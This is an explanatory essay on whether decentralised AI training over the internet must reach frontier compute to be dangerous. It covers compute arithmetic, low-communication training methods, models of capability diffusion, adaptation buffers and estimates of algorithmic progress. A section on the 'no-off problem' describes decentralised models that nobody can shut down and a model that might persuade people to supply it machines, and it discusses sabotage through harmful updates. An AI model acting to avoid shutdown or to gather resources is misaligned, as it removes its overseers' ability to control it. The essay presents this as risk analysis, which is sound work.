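# Whether Distributed Training Must Reach the Frontier to Pose Safety Risks

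## What distributed training is and what "the frontier" means

Distributed training means training one AI model on hardware at physically separate sites, connected by links much slower than those inside a data centre. Several groups now do this over ordinary internet connections, on machines with many different owners. Epoch AI estimated in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computing power used for the largest models trained in data centres, such as xAI's Grok 4.

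It would be a good reason if only the most capable models of the day could help cause severe harm. It would be a much weaker one if harm becomes possible at a fixed level of capability. The computing power needed to reach a given level falls as methods improve, so a run too small to matter today may be large enough in a few years. In either case, the factor of 1,000 compares only the amount of arithmetic performed.

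### Training compute

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. During training the computer feeds the model text in small units called tokens (a word or part of a word) and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next token better. The usual measure of a run's size is the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of them a single arithmetic step. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, a standard approximation of the total C is

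C = 6ND

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition (2 FLOP), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much (4 FLOP). The formula leaves out some smaller terms. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, N counts only the parameters in use.

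As an example, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a model of 72 billion parameters that participants trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. That gives

C = 6 × (7.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

which falls inside the range of 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ that Epoch AI gives for the largest internet runs. A run 1,000 times larger would take about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If its developer scaled parameters and data together, which is the usual advice for spending compute well, both would grow by a factor of about 32, for a model of some 2.3 trillion parameters and 35 trillion tokens. So the gap is less outlandish than "a thousand times" may suggest, though still very large in money and chips. It is also a gap in inputs. With better data or a better training method the same C produces a more capable model, and researchers call this yield per unit of compute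 algorithmic efficiency.

The phases of training use very different amounts of compute. In pre-training, the first and usually largest phase, the model learns from a very large body of text. Post-training then adapts the model, either by fine-tuning it on examples of the desired behaviour or by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. Lidin and colleagues turned their model into a chat assistant by fine-tuning it on a further 14.8 billion tokens. By the same formula, this took about 6.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, a little over 1% of the compute used for pre-training.

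They also published the parameters under a licence that lets anyone use and change them. A model whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify is called an open-weight model. Someone who downloads one gets its pre-training for free and pays only for any training they add, so the size of their own training run can be a very poor guide to what the finished model can do.

### Training over slow links

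In data parallelism, the simplest way to share the work, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own slice of the data. It then computes a gradient, a list of proposed adjustments with one number for every parameter, and all the groups average their gradients before anyone takes the next step. Every step therefore moves an amount of data as large as the model, and chips do no training while they wait for it. Inside a data centre, short and very fast cables keep the wait short enough to be practical. Epoch AI calculated that over a home connection with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second, a single exchange for a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would take about 8 days. Its training needed some 235,000 such exchanges, so the run would last about 5,000 years. Distance adds further delay because, as the Epoch researcher Ege Erdil pointed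 out in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, signals in optical fibre travel at only two-thirds of the speed of light and lose more time at every connection.

Low-communication methods reduce how often sites exchange data and how much they send each time. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) had each site train its own copy of the model for 500 steps and then send only the changes in its parameters. The method averages these changes, updates the shared model with the average (plus some momentum from earlier rounds) and sends the new version back to every site. With eight sites, this worked slightly better than synchronising at every step and used 500 times less communication, but the largest model tested had only 400 million parameters. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) cut the necessary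 bandwidth about a hundredfold by sending the model in pieces, letting sites keep training during the transfer, and rounding each number to 4 bits. Covenant-72B used heavier compression. Each site trained for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, then sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes and kept a running record of the rest to add to later updates. This shrank the updates by a factor of more than 146. An exchange took about 70 seconds on average, and the chips spent roughly 94.5% of their time computing.

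### One owner or many

The main reason for large companies to train across several sites is electricity. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that the largest runs already drew well over 100 megawatts and that projections put them at 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, which is very hard to supply in one place. A single site can also have too few chips. OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as quoted on the web page *GPT 4.5*, said that the compute for GPT-4.5 "was not available as part of one cluster" and that the company had to turn to "multicluster training". The distance between the clusters is not public.

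Google has been more open about its methods. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the company trained a model of 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation would have allowed. The main change in this version is that sites no longer wait for one another. A central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more data, and lets slower sites catch up later. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) simulated 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, so that there was more than one failure a minute. Splitting the chips into eight loosely coupled groups kept 88% of the cluster's time productive, compared with 58% for standard training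 that drops failed chips and continues. Test scores matched those of standard training for models of up to 9 billion parameters, which are still far smaller than the industry's leading models.

Start-ups and volunteer networks use much the same mathematics for a different purpose, to assemble a run that no participant could afford alone. Unlike Google, they have to deal with strangers, who may drop out in the middle of a run, copy someone else's work or send a harmful update. In the Covenant-72B run, a validator program checked whether each of a sample of contributions reduced the model's error, and rewarded participants accordingly. Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to bring at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are data-centre chips.

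Kryś and colleagues use "distributed" only for training in which a single organisation coordinates many sites, as with GPT-4.5. They call training "decentralised" when a community supplies the hardware and no central body coordinates the run. Their example is INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the start-up Prime Intellect trained with outside contributors, though they acknowledge that no project had yet become fully decentralised. Here, "distributed training" covers both arrangements, and "decentralised training" means that many independent parties supply the hardware, whether or not anyone coordinates them.

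The factor of 1,000 applies only to decentralised training. A company that links its own data centres can train at the very largest scale, and it can also borrow any improvement that the decentralised projects find. Kryś and colleagues make this point when they predict that the biggest companies will keep their lead. Better low-communication methods may therefore let a pooled run achieve more without bringing it any closer to those companies.

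### The compute frontier and the capability frontier

"The frontier" can mean either the most training compute that any developer has used as of a given date (the compute frontier) or the highest performance that any model has reached (the capability frontier). The two usually advance together, since models trained with more compute tend to be better, but one can advance without the other.

The clearest case is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor, yet outperformed it on many useful tasks such as coding and search. The gain came from post-training. Until about September 2024, most language models had received some 100 times more compute in pre-training than in post-training. New reinforcement-learning techniques for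 "reasoning" models then made extra post-training so productive that, by Epoch's rough estimate, a developer could cut pre-training by a factor of ten and get the same performance. In Epoch's illustration, a model that once took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would now take $20 million and $2 million.

A model trained with more compute is not always more capable than its smaller competitors. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, said he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. This is one analyst's reading of a company's private view, so it is weak evidence on its own. But Epoch AI also found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, while the compute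 of the largest runs was growing about fivefold a year. Some of the largest models of the period, including Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly beat their smaller competitors.

A gap in compute is thus an unreliable measure of a gap in capability. It is less clear how much this helps a small developer. Epoch's comparison covers only the final training run, and Epoch thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute, including experiments, than developing GPT-4.5. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. The final run was smaller partly because of expensive research, which outsiders can imitate only once the methods are known. If a large model writes the training data for a smaller one, the compute used for the large model arguably belongs in the smaller one's total as well. Even if Epoch's factor of ten is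 right, it is much smaller than a factor of 1,000.

### Three routes from a small run to a dangerous model

The most direct route is cheaper training from scratch. As methods, data and chips improve, a decentralised project can pre-train a model that matches what a leading company achieved some years earlier with far more compute. Epoch AI estimates from published scaling experiments that going from one site to eight under DiLoCo reduces performance as much as losing a third of the training compute. If that trend is naively extended to 10,000 sites, a run would need about six times the compute of a centralised one for an equal result. This penalty is significant but modest compared with the 1,000-fold gap, and falling prices could offset it.

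Post-training an open-weight model avoids most of the cost of developing one, because another organisation has already paid for the pre-training. The danger depends on how capable open models are, and they have not been far behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* predicts that frontier capabilities will be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. Post-training also suits scattered hardware better than pre-training does. Much of the work in reinforcement learning is generating attempts at tasks, which each site can do on its own with a copy of the model that is a few updates out of date. Comparisons of pre-training runs, such as the factor of 1,000, do not cover this route, because most of the compute went into a model that someone else trained.

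A developer could also train a model specialised in one field, for example on protein or DNA sequences instead of the whole web. Such a model might be unable to hold a conversation but still do one hazardous task as well as a far larger general model, or do something the general model cannot. Its distance from the compute frontier would then hardly matter, because the largest runs spread their compute over every subject. The main doubt is whether an untrained user could carry out an attack with it, since a narrow tool may supply only one step and leave the user to plan the rest, interpret the output and do the physical work.

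## Theoretical arguments: a fixed danger level or the distance to the leader

A small developer usually reaches a given capability later than the leading companies, whichever of these routes it takes. The theoretical dispute is over whether that delay only postpones the danger or gives defenders with better models a chance to offset it.

### One efficiency gain, two effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, built a simple model of how capabilities spread. A developer spends an amount of money i on training compute. Hardware prices determine how much compute b the money buys, so b = f_h(i), and algorithmic efficiency determines what performance p the compute buys, so p = f_a(b). Combining the two gives

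p = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i)

where f_c, which they call compute efficiency, rises over time as chips get cheaper and methods improve. Performance here means something directly measurable, such as how well a model predicts text. A capability is something the model can do in the real world with that performance, such as solving coding problems, and it may appear abruptly even while performance improves smoothly.

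Rising efficiency lowers the cost of reaching a given performance (the access effect) and raises the performance that a given budget buys (the performance effect). Pilz and his co-authors don't specify how performance grows with spending, so the following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose a model's score is the base-10 logarithm of the product of efficiency and spending in dollars, and efficiency starts at 1. Then $100 million buys a score of 8. If efficiency rises tenfold, a score of 8 costs only $10 million, and $100 million buys a score of 9.

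The paper distinguishes between large investors that advance the frontier, secondary developers with smaller but still significant budgets, and individuals or small collaborations with very little compute. In a hypothetical example, these three groups spend $1 billion, $10 million and $100,000 respectively, and a dangerous capability X appears at a score of 10.

| Efficiency relative to the start | Cost of reaching X | Score for $1 billion | Score for $10 million | Score for $100,000 |
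| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $10 billion | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| 10 | $1 billion | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 1,000 | $10 million | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| 100,000 | $100,000 | 14 | 12 | 10 |

The largest investor reaches dangerous capability X first because the largest budget buys the highest score at every date. The others reach it later without increasing their budgets. By the time the secondary developer reaches X, the leader has advanced to a score of 12 and may have reached an even more dangerous capability Y, as Heim and Pilz point out in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*.

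In this example the delay T depends only on the ratio of the two budgets, R, and the factor g by which efficiency improves each year:

T = ln R / ln g

For a budget 1,000 times smaller than the leader's, the delay T is about 5 years if efficiency improves fourfold a year and 3 years if it improves tenfold. The true rate has to be measured. The delay is shorter if the small developer's budget also grows.

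The model makes three simplifying assumptions: each developer's spending stays constant, everyone benefits equally from better chips and methods, and developers can use only the models they train themselves. Dropping the first two tends to widen the lead. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. OpenAI also published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of those details for GPT-4. Dropping the third can eliminate the lead. If the largest investor in the table publishes its model's parameters, the developer with $100,000 has X the same day, and so does anyone who steals them. The delay therefore protects people only while the parameters of leading models stay private.

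It also gives no warning unless the leader notices what its model can do. In the later, peer-reviewed version of the paper, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) emphasize the "critical period" between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious users. But they concede that without rigorous testing, some capabilities may be discovered only after a model is widely available. In that case, most of the critical period would be over by the time the leader learned of the capability, and others might have found it first.

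Performance ceilings can also shrink the leader's advantage. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra compute has improved accuracy very little since. If a dangerous capability lies just below such a ceiling, the leader stops improving while cheaper training lets others catch up. The leader's model is then no better than theirs, though the leader can still run more copies of it or run them faster.

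The developers that spend the most on training don't necessarily lead in every capability. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. Pilz and his co-authors expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, but they name biological tools like AlphaFold as a likely exception.

### When a better model elsewhere reduces the danger

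For some types of harm, the second model to reach a dangerous capability can be as dangerous as the first. Suppose a model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. The virus is no less infectious if a company has a much better model. The company might use its model to look for a treatment, but Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find cures for toxic agents that a somewhat weaker one helped to develop. Somebody also has to test, manufacture and distribute the cure, and a better model speeds up only some of that work. Harms like this give the strongest support for a fixed danger level, because an attacker needs a model that is good enough and gains little from having the best one.

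Even here the danger level is not fixed for good. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2026), stress that an attacker who has the information must still buy materials, gain access to specialised equipment, and apply practical know-how that is hard to learn from a text. If the companies that make synthetic DNA screen their orders well, the same model becomes less useful to an attacker. Stocks of protective equipment, or a vaccine that works against a whole family of viruses, would reduce the damage from a successful attack. All of these measures raise the capability an attacker needs, whether or not anyone has trained a better model.

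A software flaw is different because a repair removes it. If a company's strong model finds a flaw and the software's developers fix it, a weaker model that finds it a year later can't exploit it on an updated machine. Kapoor and Narayanan see a precedent in the automatic bug-finding tools that have outperformed unaided people for years. Anyone, including attackers, could download these tools, yet the tools became a core part of defence, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test. On this view, a hacking model's danger depends mostly on how far it is ahead of the defenders' models.

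The weak point in this argument is the time between finding a flaw and repairing it. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to look for flaws before attackers have a similar model. According to Aspen Digital's review of the results, Mythos flagged some 23,000 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, and checks confirmed 1,587 of them as serious. By 22 May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. These figures are early, and Anthropic did not release the underlying data, but the shortage of people able to write and test repairs is probably real.

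Even after a flaw has been fixed, the update has to be installed on the machines that need it. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) note in *Beyond Glasswing* that hospitals, utilities and port authorities have long spent too little on security and cannot easily interrupt their operations to install updates. Some flaws are in the hardware itself, which can stay in service for decades. For a hospital running old software, the danger level is about as fixed as it is for a virus, because any model that can exploit last year's flaws can attack it, however far the frontier has moved since.

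Danger depends on rank most clearly in contests. In high-speed trading, for example, a slightly faster program takes nearly all the profit. But few of the catastrophic harms in this debate work this way. In biology and computer security, an attacker's model has to overcome the defences in place. The best model in existence affects the outcome only if someone has used it to improve those defences.

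### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner starts from the same observation about falling costs and distinguishes "frontier targets" from "fixed-capability targets". A government tracking how fast the leaders are advancing has a frontier target, and it can watch a handful of very large training runs. A government that wants to stop novices from engineering smallpox in a garage has a fixed-capability target, and it must control a level of capability that more people can afford every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil are enough and the authorities have to inspect everyone with a large plot of land. Permanent restriction would become more invasive and less effective.

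Her alternative is to treat the gap between the leading models and the widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already defined adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread, and Toner adds a deadline for doing so. She suggests that developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open versions of their newest models, which postpones its end. They can also forecast dangerous capabilities earlier, for example with trials that measure how much a model helps people with biological work, which brings its start forward. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun.

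In the model above, a defence that takes D years to put in place works only if D is shorter than the buffer. With a 1,000-fold gap in budgets and a fourfold yearly gain in efficiency, a project that trains from scratch would leave defenders about five years. But Ee and Kraprayoon put the usual lag of open-weight models at about eight months. If both figures held, open models would end the buffer years before any decentralised pre-training run did. Kryś and colleagues think decentralised training could become an especially important way for capabilities to spread if the companies that now publish their models' parameters stopped doing so.

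A buffer achieves nothing unless people use it. Ee and Kraprayoon compare restricted access to a quarantine. China kept Covid-19 largely under control for two years, but its vaccines were less potent than the Western mRNA vaccines and too few elderly people took them, so many people died when the restrictions ended. For computer security, they want governments to choose which defenders to help first, pay to turn models into tools that a water company can use, and send engineers to install them. Their worry seems justified, because few of the reported flaws were repaired in the first weeks of Glasswing.

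Governments may waste the time a buffer gives them, for political reasons. Preparing a society takes money and cooperation from many agencies, companies and local authorities, whereas a government can restrict a few AI companies by executive order. Kapoor and Narayanan think this is why restriction is attractive and why governments have invested so little in resilience. They still prefer resilience, because a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat a policy that relied on restriction alone. One could instead argue that a longer delay is more valuable if governments are bad at preparing, but anyone who argues this has to explain what will be different when the delay ends.

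A buffer can also be shorter than it looks. Just Security reported that at least one group had gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. Toner says a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, perhaps with almost no warning. She is pessimistic about society's chances if several such threats arrive within a few years. Ee and Kraprayoon acknowledge that restricting access also delays useful applications and makes it harder for outsiders to check a company's claims about its own model.

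### Whether small models converge on large ones

So far the leader has kept its advantage indefinitely unless it hit a ceiling. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that for text prediction there is a ceiling, and that small developers will therefore approach the performance of large ones even if the large ones keep raising their spending exponentially. They measure performance by loss, the average penalty for poor predictions of the next token, for which lower is better. With well-balanced training, loss falls with compute C roughly as

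L(C) = A C^(−α) + L₀

where A = 1070, α = 0.155 and L₀ = 1.7. No amount of compute gets the loss below L₀, because human text is partly unpredictable. The small exponent α means that each further reduction costs far more than the last.

They compare a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000 with a leader who starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by about 3.57 every year. Both benefit from hardware that improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms that improve by a factor of 2.8, or about 3.92 together. For the leader the combined growth is about 14-fold a year. After t years the difference in loss is

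ΔL = A[(3.92ᵗ C₀)^(−α) − (14ᵗ C₀)^(−α)]

where C₀, the compute that $1,000 buys at the start, is 10²⁰ FLOP. Working this through, the gap grows at first and peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years, when the leader is spending 70 times as much as its rival. After 10 years the leader is spending about 340,000 times as much, yet the gap has shrunk to 0.09. Both are approaching the same floor and the leader, being closer to it, has less left to gain.

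The same equations show a widening gap if one measures it in time. After 10 years the meek developer would need another 9.3 years to match the leader's current loss, and this delay keeps growing for as long as the leader's spending does. Convergence also does not bring forward the date at which $1,000 buys a given level of performance. That date depends only on the factor of 3.92. The Meek Models argument therefore changes little for harms with a fixed danger level. It matters more for harms that depend on how the attacker's model compares with the defender's, since it implies that a defender's enormous budget would eventually buy a model hardly better than the attacker's.

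Whether "hardly better" is right depends on how loss translates into capability. Gundlach and his co-authors give two reasons to think it does so fairly directly. In their data, scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, follow an S-shaped curve as loss falls, so two models with nearly equal loss get nearly equal scores. They also calculate how much ordinary text an ideal observer would have to read to tell which of two models predicts it better. By their formula, with a 5% chance of error, this takes about 13 tokens when the gap is at its peak and about 30 after 10 years. The difference becomes harder to notice, but 30 tokens is only a sentence or two, and they note that specialised text would reveal it sooner.

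The leader's advantage lasts longer on long tasks. If a task has p steps and a model gets each right with probability q, it completes the whole task with probability qᵖ, assuming the steps are independent. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 50-step task in about 61% of attempts, compared with 8% for a model that is right 95% of the time. The paper finds the same pattern with tasks of two to five steps. An attack on a computer network may well take dozens of steps, so a gap in accuracy that looks trivial on an exam could determine whether the attack works.

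The assumptions also seem weaker than they did for earlier language models. One is that all developers share the same algorithmic progress, which is doubtful because the leading companies are secretive. More importantly, the derivation assumes that models learn to predict a fixed body of human text. As the case of GPT-5 showed, much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, which can take a model beyond anything in the text. Gundlach and his co-authors accept that reinforcement learning and synthetic data may invalidate their result, and that in adversarial settings a developer with exponentially growing compute might continue to extend its lead.

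Their own check against real models gave mixed results. Among models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens to use, the best had come very close to the best models at any price. This supports a separate part of their argument, about the cost of running models rather than training them. They assume that the size of model a fixed budget can run grows ninefold a year, which would let users catch up much faster than developers. They had no good estimates of training compute, so they used parameter counts instead. By that measure the gap looked constant or even growing, and they call the evidence inconclusive. Planning on convergence in training would be unwise on this evidence alone.

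If convergence does come, the leader's model will be clearly superior for less time than the leader's budget would suggest. Gundlach and colleagues call this period a "governance window", during which trusted organisations can learn to handle powerful models before everyone has them. They add that a safe organisation could lengthen the window by investing more, though the longer lead would also let a small group accumulate power.

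### Models that nobody can switch off

Loss of control is a separate risk from misuse. If models above some level turn out to be inherently uncontrollable, the leader may recognise this and decide not to deploy one, but falling costs will still let someone else build one later. Pilz and colleagues note that a stronger model would then be little help as a defence, since it might be just as hard to control. Toner excludes this risk from her argument about buffers, on the grounds that societies have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

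Decentralised training adds a more specific difficulty, which Alexander Long of Pluralis Research, a start-up in this field, considers the most significant long-term risk of the approach (*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, 2024). He describes a network in which participants supply compute in return for credentials that represent a share of the model's ownership and that they can use or sell. Each machine holds only a piece of the model, and other machines hold spare copies of that piece. For the credentials to keep their value, assembling a complete copy must cost more than training the model again. Otherwise someone could take a copy and run it more cheaply in an ordinary data centre, and nobody would have a reason to help train it.

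When a company runs a model in its own data centres, a few people can cut the power. In Long's network, the model keeps running as long as enough machines stay online to hold it. To stop it, the participants would all have to withdraw at nearly the same time. Anyone earning money from the model would lose that income by leaving, and each departure would make room for a newcomer who wants to earn money from it. A model good enough at influencing people could attract more machines to the network, and Long points out that the model would not need self-awareness or goals of its own to do this.

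Outsiders might still be able to wreck a training run by repeatedly joining it and sending harmful updates. This could work if the network checks only a sample of contributions and penalises cheating by destroying a deposit, because someone desperate to stop the run could accept losing the deposits. If the network could verify all work almost perfectly and with little overhead, the sabotage would fail, and Long thinks physically disrupting the communication links might be the only option left. The protection a decentralised project needs against sabotage therefore also makes it harder to stop in an emergency. Harmful updates would have no effect on a model that has finished training.

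Long nevertheless concludes that decentralisation would lower the overall risk from frontier models. Shared ownership would spread power that a few companies now hold and weaken their incentive to race one another. Smaller countries could own part of a leading model instead of depending on foreign suppliers. Public training data and methods would make it harder to hide malicious behaviour in a model. And because no complete copy would circulate, nobody could remove the safeguards on their own, as anyone can with an open-weight model.

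These benefits are plausible but depend heavily on the design. Long does not specify how to make a model impossible to extract, and Covenant-72B lacks this protection because its participants published the model. Long also goes too far in claiming that openness removes the whole risk of hidden behaviour, because public training data is useful but does not reveal every behaviour that a model will learn from it. His main benefit is also in tension with his main risk, since a model that can be changed only with the consent of many participants is hard for one bad actor to misuse but also hard for one responsible actor to shut down.

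Kryś and colleagues find no clear solution to the no-off problem, which they define more narrowly than a general worry about open models. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, but running it at large scale takes specialised chips that usually sit in data centres and cost more than most people can afford, so a government can still intervene. A true peer-to-peer network, in which machines coordinate directly with one another, might remove that option for both training and use. Kryś and colleagues expect AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, to make the problem worse.

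Parts of the technology for such a network already exist. Long cites Petals, a system that splits a model across volunteers' computers and has run a 70-billion-parameter model at up to 6 tokens per second. That is about as fast as a person reads, adequate for a conversation but slow for an agent with a long task.

The danger from such a network depends little on how its model ranks against others, but it does depend on what the model can do, since a model that cannot cause serious harm needs no emergency stop. Kryś and his co-authors propose judging decentralised AI by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what existing technology already makes possible. They think governments may not need to intervene if decentralised AI lags well behind the frontier and defences are adequate. This test is sensible for misuse, because a lagging model mostly offers attackers what they can get elsewhere.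 It is less reassuring for shutdown, because a company can switch off a better model in its own data centre, while there might be no one able to switch off a worse one spread across thousands of machines.

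## Measurements of how fast the compute for a given capability falls

How long a decentralised project takes to match today's leading model depends heavily on how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls. A project with a thousandth of the leader's compute would take about 6 years if the requirement falls threefold a year, and less than 2 years if it falls sixtyfold. Researchers have published estimates of both rates, and some small-scale experiments suggest a much slower one.

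### Holding performance fixed

To measure the decline, a researcher chooses a score on some test, finds the models that reach it, and records when each came out and how much compute its training took. The researcher then fits a line through the models that set a new low. If the requirement falls from C₀ to C₁ over t years, the yearly factor is

g = (C₀ / C₁)^(1/t)

According to Heim and Pilz, training a program to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. That is a 200-fold fall in four years, or about 3.8-fold a year. Chips account for a factor of 4, since the computing power that a dollar buys doubled roughly every two years. Better software accounts for the remaining factor of 50, or about 2.7 a year, and only this part reduces the number of FLOP. The software rate agrees fairly well with their separate figure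 for image-recognition algorithms, which halved the necessary compute every nine months (2.5-fold a year).

The result also depends on the target score. Hernandez and Brown (2020) re-implemented 15 image-recognition models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 model, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI, in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, points out that an easier target would have shown less progress, because early models could reach it with a modest increase in compute. With a harder target, almost the whole gain would have been attributed to better algorithms, since early models might have needed arbitrarily large amounts of compute to reach it.

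### Estimates for language models

The figure from which most later work starts is about 3-fold a year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and his co-authors analysed hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. Their yardstick was loss, and they began with a standard equation for how it falls with the number of parameters N and training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

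Here E is the floor on the loss, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its dataset grow. The paper treats progress as multiplying the effective size of the model and dataset by a factor that grows exponentially with time. The best fit implied that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, a gain of roughly 22,000-fold over the period.

With updated data, the 95% confidence interval for the yearly factor runs from 1.5 to 64. This interval does not include error from the equation's assumption that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Some clearly have better methods than others, and Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction and that true progress might be up to nine times slower. Ho concedes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the objection may be devastating.

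Several other estimates are close to the original one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists a guess of about 4-fold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a figure of about 3-fold a year that another group derived from open models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The agreement may be partly luck, because one estimate is an informal guess and the others rest on quite different data.

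Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with scores on benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare their models. A single benchmark is useful only for a short time, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones near 100%. The researchers therefore combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks and gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on one common scale. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and its expected score follows an S-shaped curve above and below that point. They then related capability to training compute F:

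capability = k ln F + b

In this equation k is the capability that a given proportional increase in compute buys, and b is the quality of the method. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since the models within a generation share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute for a fixed capability fell by a factor of

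g = e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

a year. The range is 1 to 50, mostly because k is so uncertain. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4, while Llama 3.1 gives 20, and Ho and colleagues distrust the latter figure but could not explain it.

The fastest estimate is in Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Scher used Epoch AI's compute estimates for models released from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For every fifth point on the index, he fitted a line through the models that had reached that score with less compute than any before them. On the median line, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year. When he weighted the lines by his own judgement of their value, the average was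 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

The individual trend lines vary greatly. The compute needed to score 50 points fell at a rate of 2-fold a year, based on two models released five weeks apart, while the compute needed to score 45 points fell at a rate of 30,000-fold a year, based on six models released within seven months. In the comments on the full post, a critic argued that two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had produced the result. Scher removed them and still got a median of 16 and a weighted average of 44, and the critic withdrew the claim.

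The critic's other objections are harder to answer. Developers of later models may have tuned them to the benchmarks, or the questions may have leaked into their training data. Reasoning models also do much of their computation while answering, and training compute doesn't include it. Scher forecast a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200, which was lower than his headline figure. The critic thought the method exaggerated progress but still expected a fall of about 13-fold, with a developer matching the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, using about 3 × 10²³ FLOP by September 2026. The largest training runs conducted over the internet have already used at least that much.

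Ho's current best guess is that the training compute needed for a given capability, including post-training, falls 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. He bases this on his judgement of a set of flawed estimates, and he says it could change from one day to the next.

### Catch-up, better data and learning from stronger models

Part of the disagreement comes from whether estimates use benchmark scores or loss. Benchmark scores reflect gains from post-training, such as the roughly tenfold compute saving that Epoch AI attributes to reasoning techniques, and loss does not. Methods that count these gains therefore find faster progress than methods that only cover pre-training, though some of the improvement in reasoning models requires extra compute each time they run.

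Scher also distinguishes catch-up progress from progress at the frontier, meaning how much more capable better methods would make the leaders' models if their compute stayed the same. Catching up can be faster because the follower knows that the goal is achievable and may know how the leader reached it. The follower can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's capability with 3% of the compute used to train BERT. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their calculation because the compute used to train the stronger model isn't counted.

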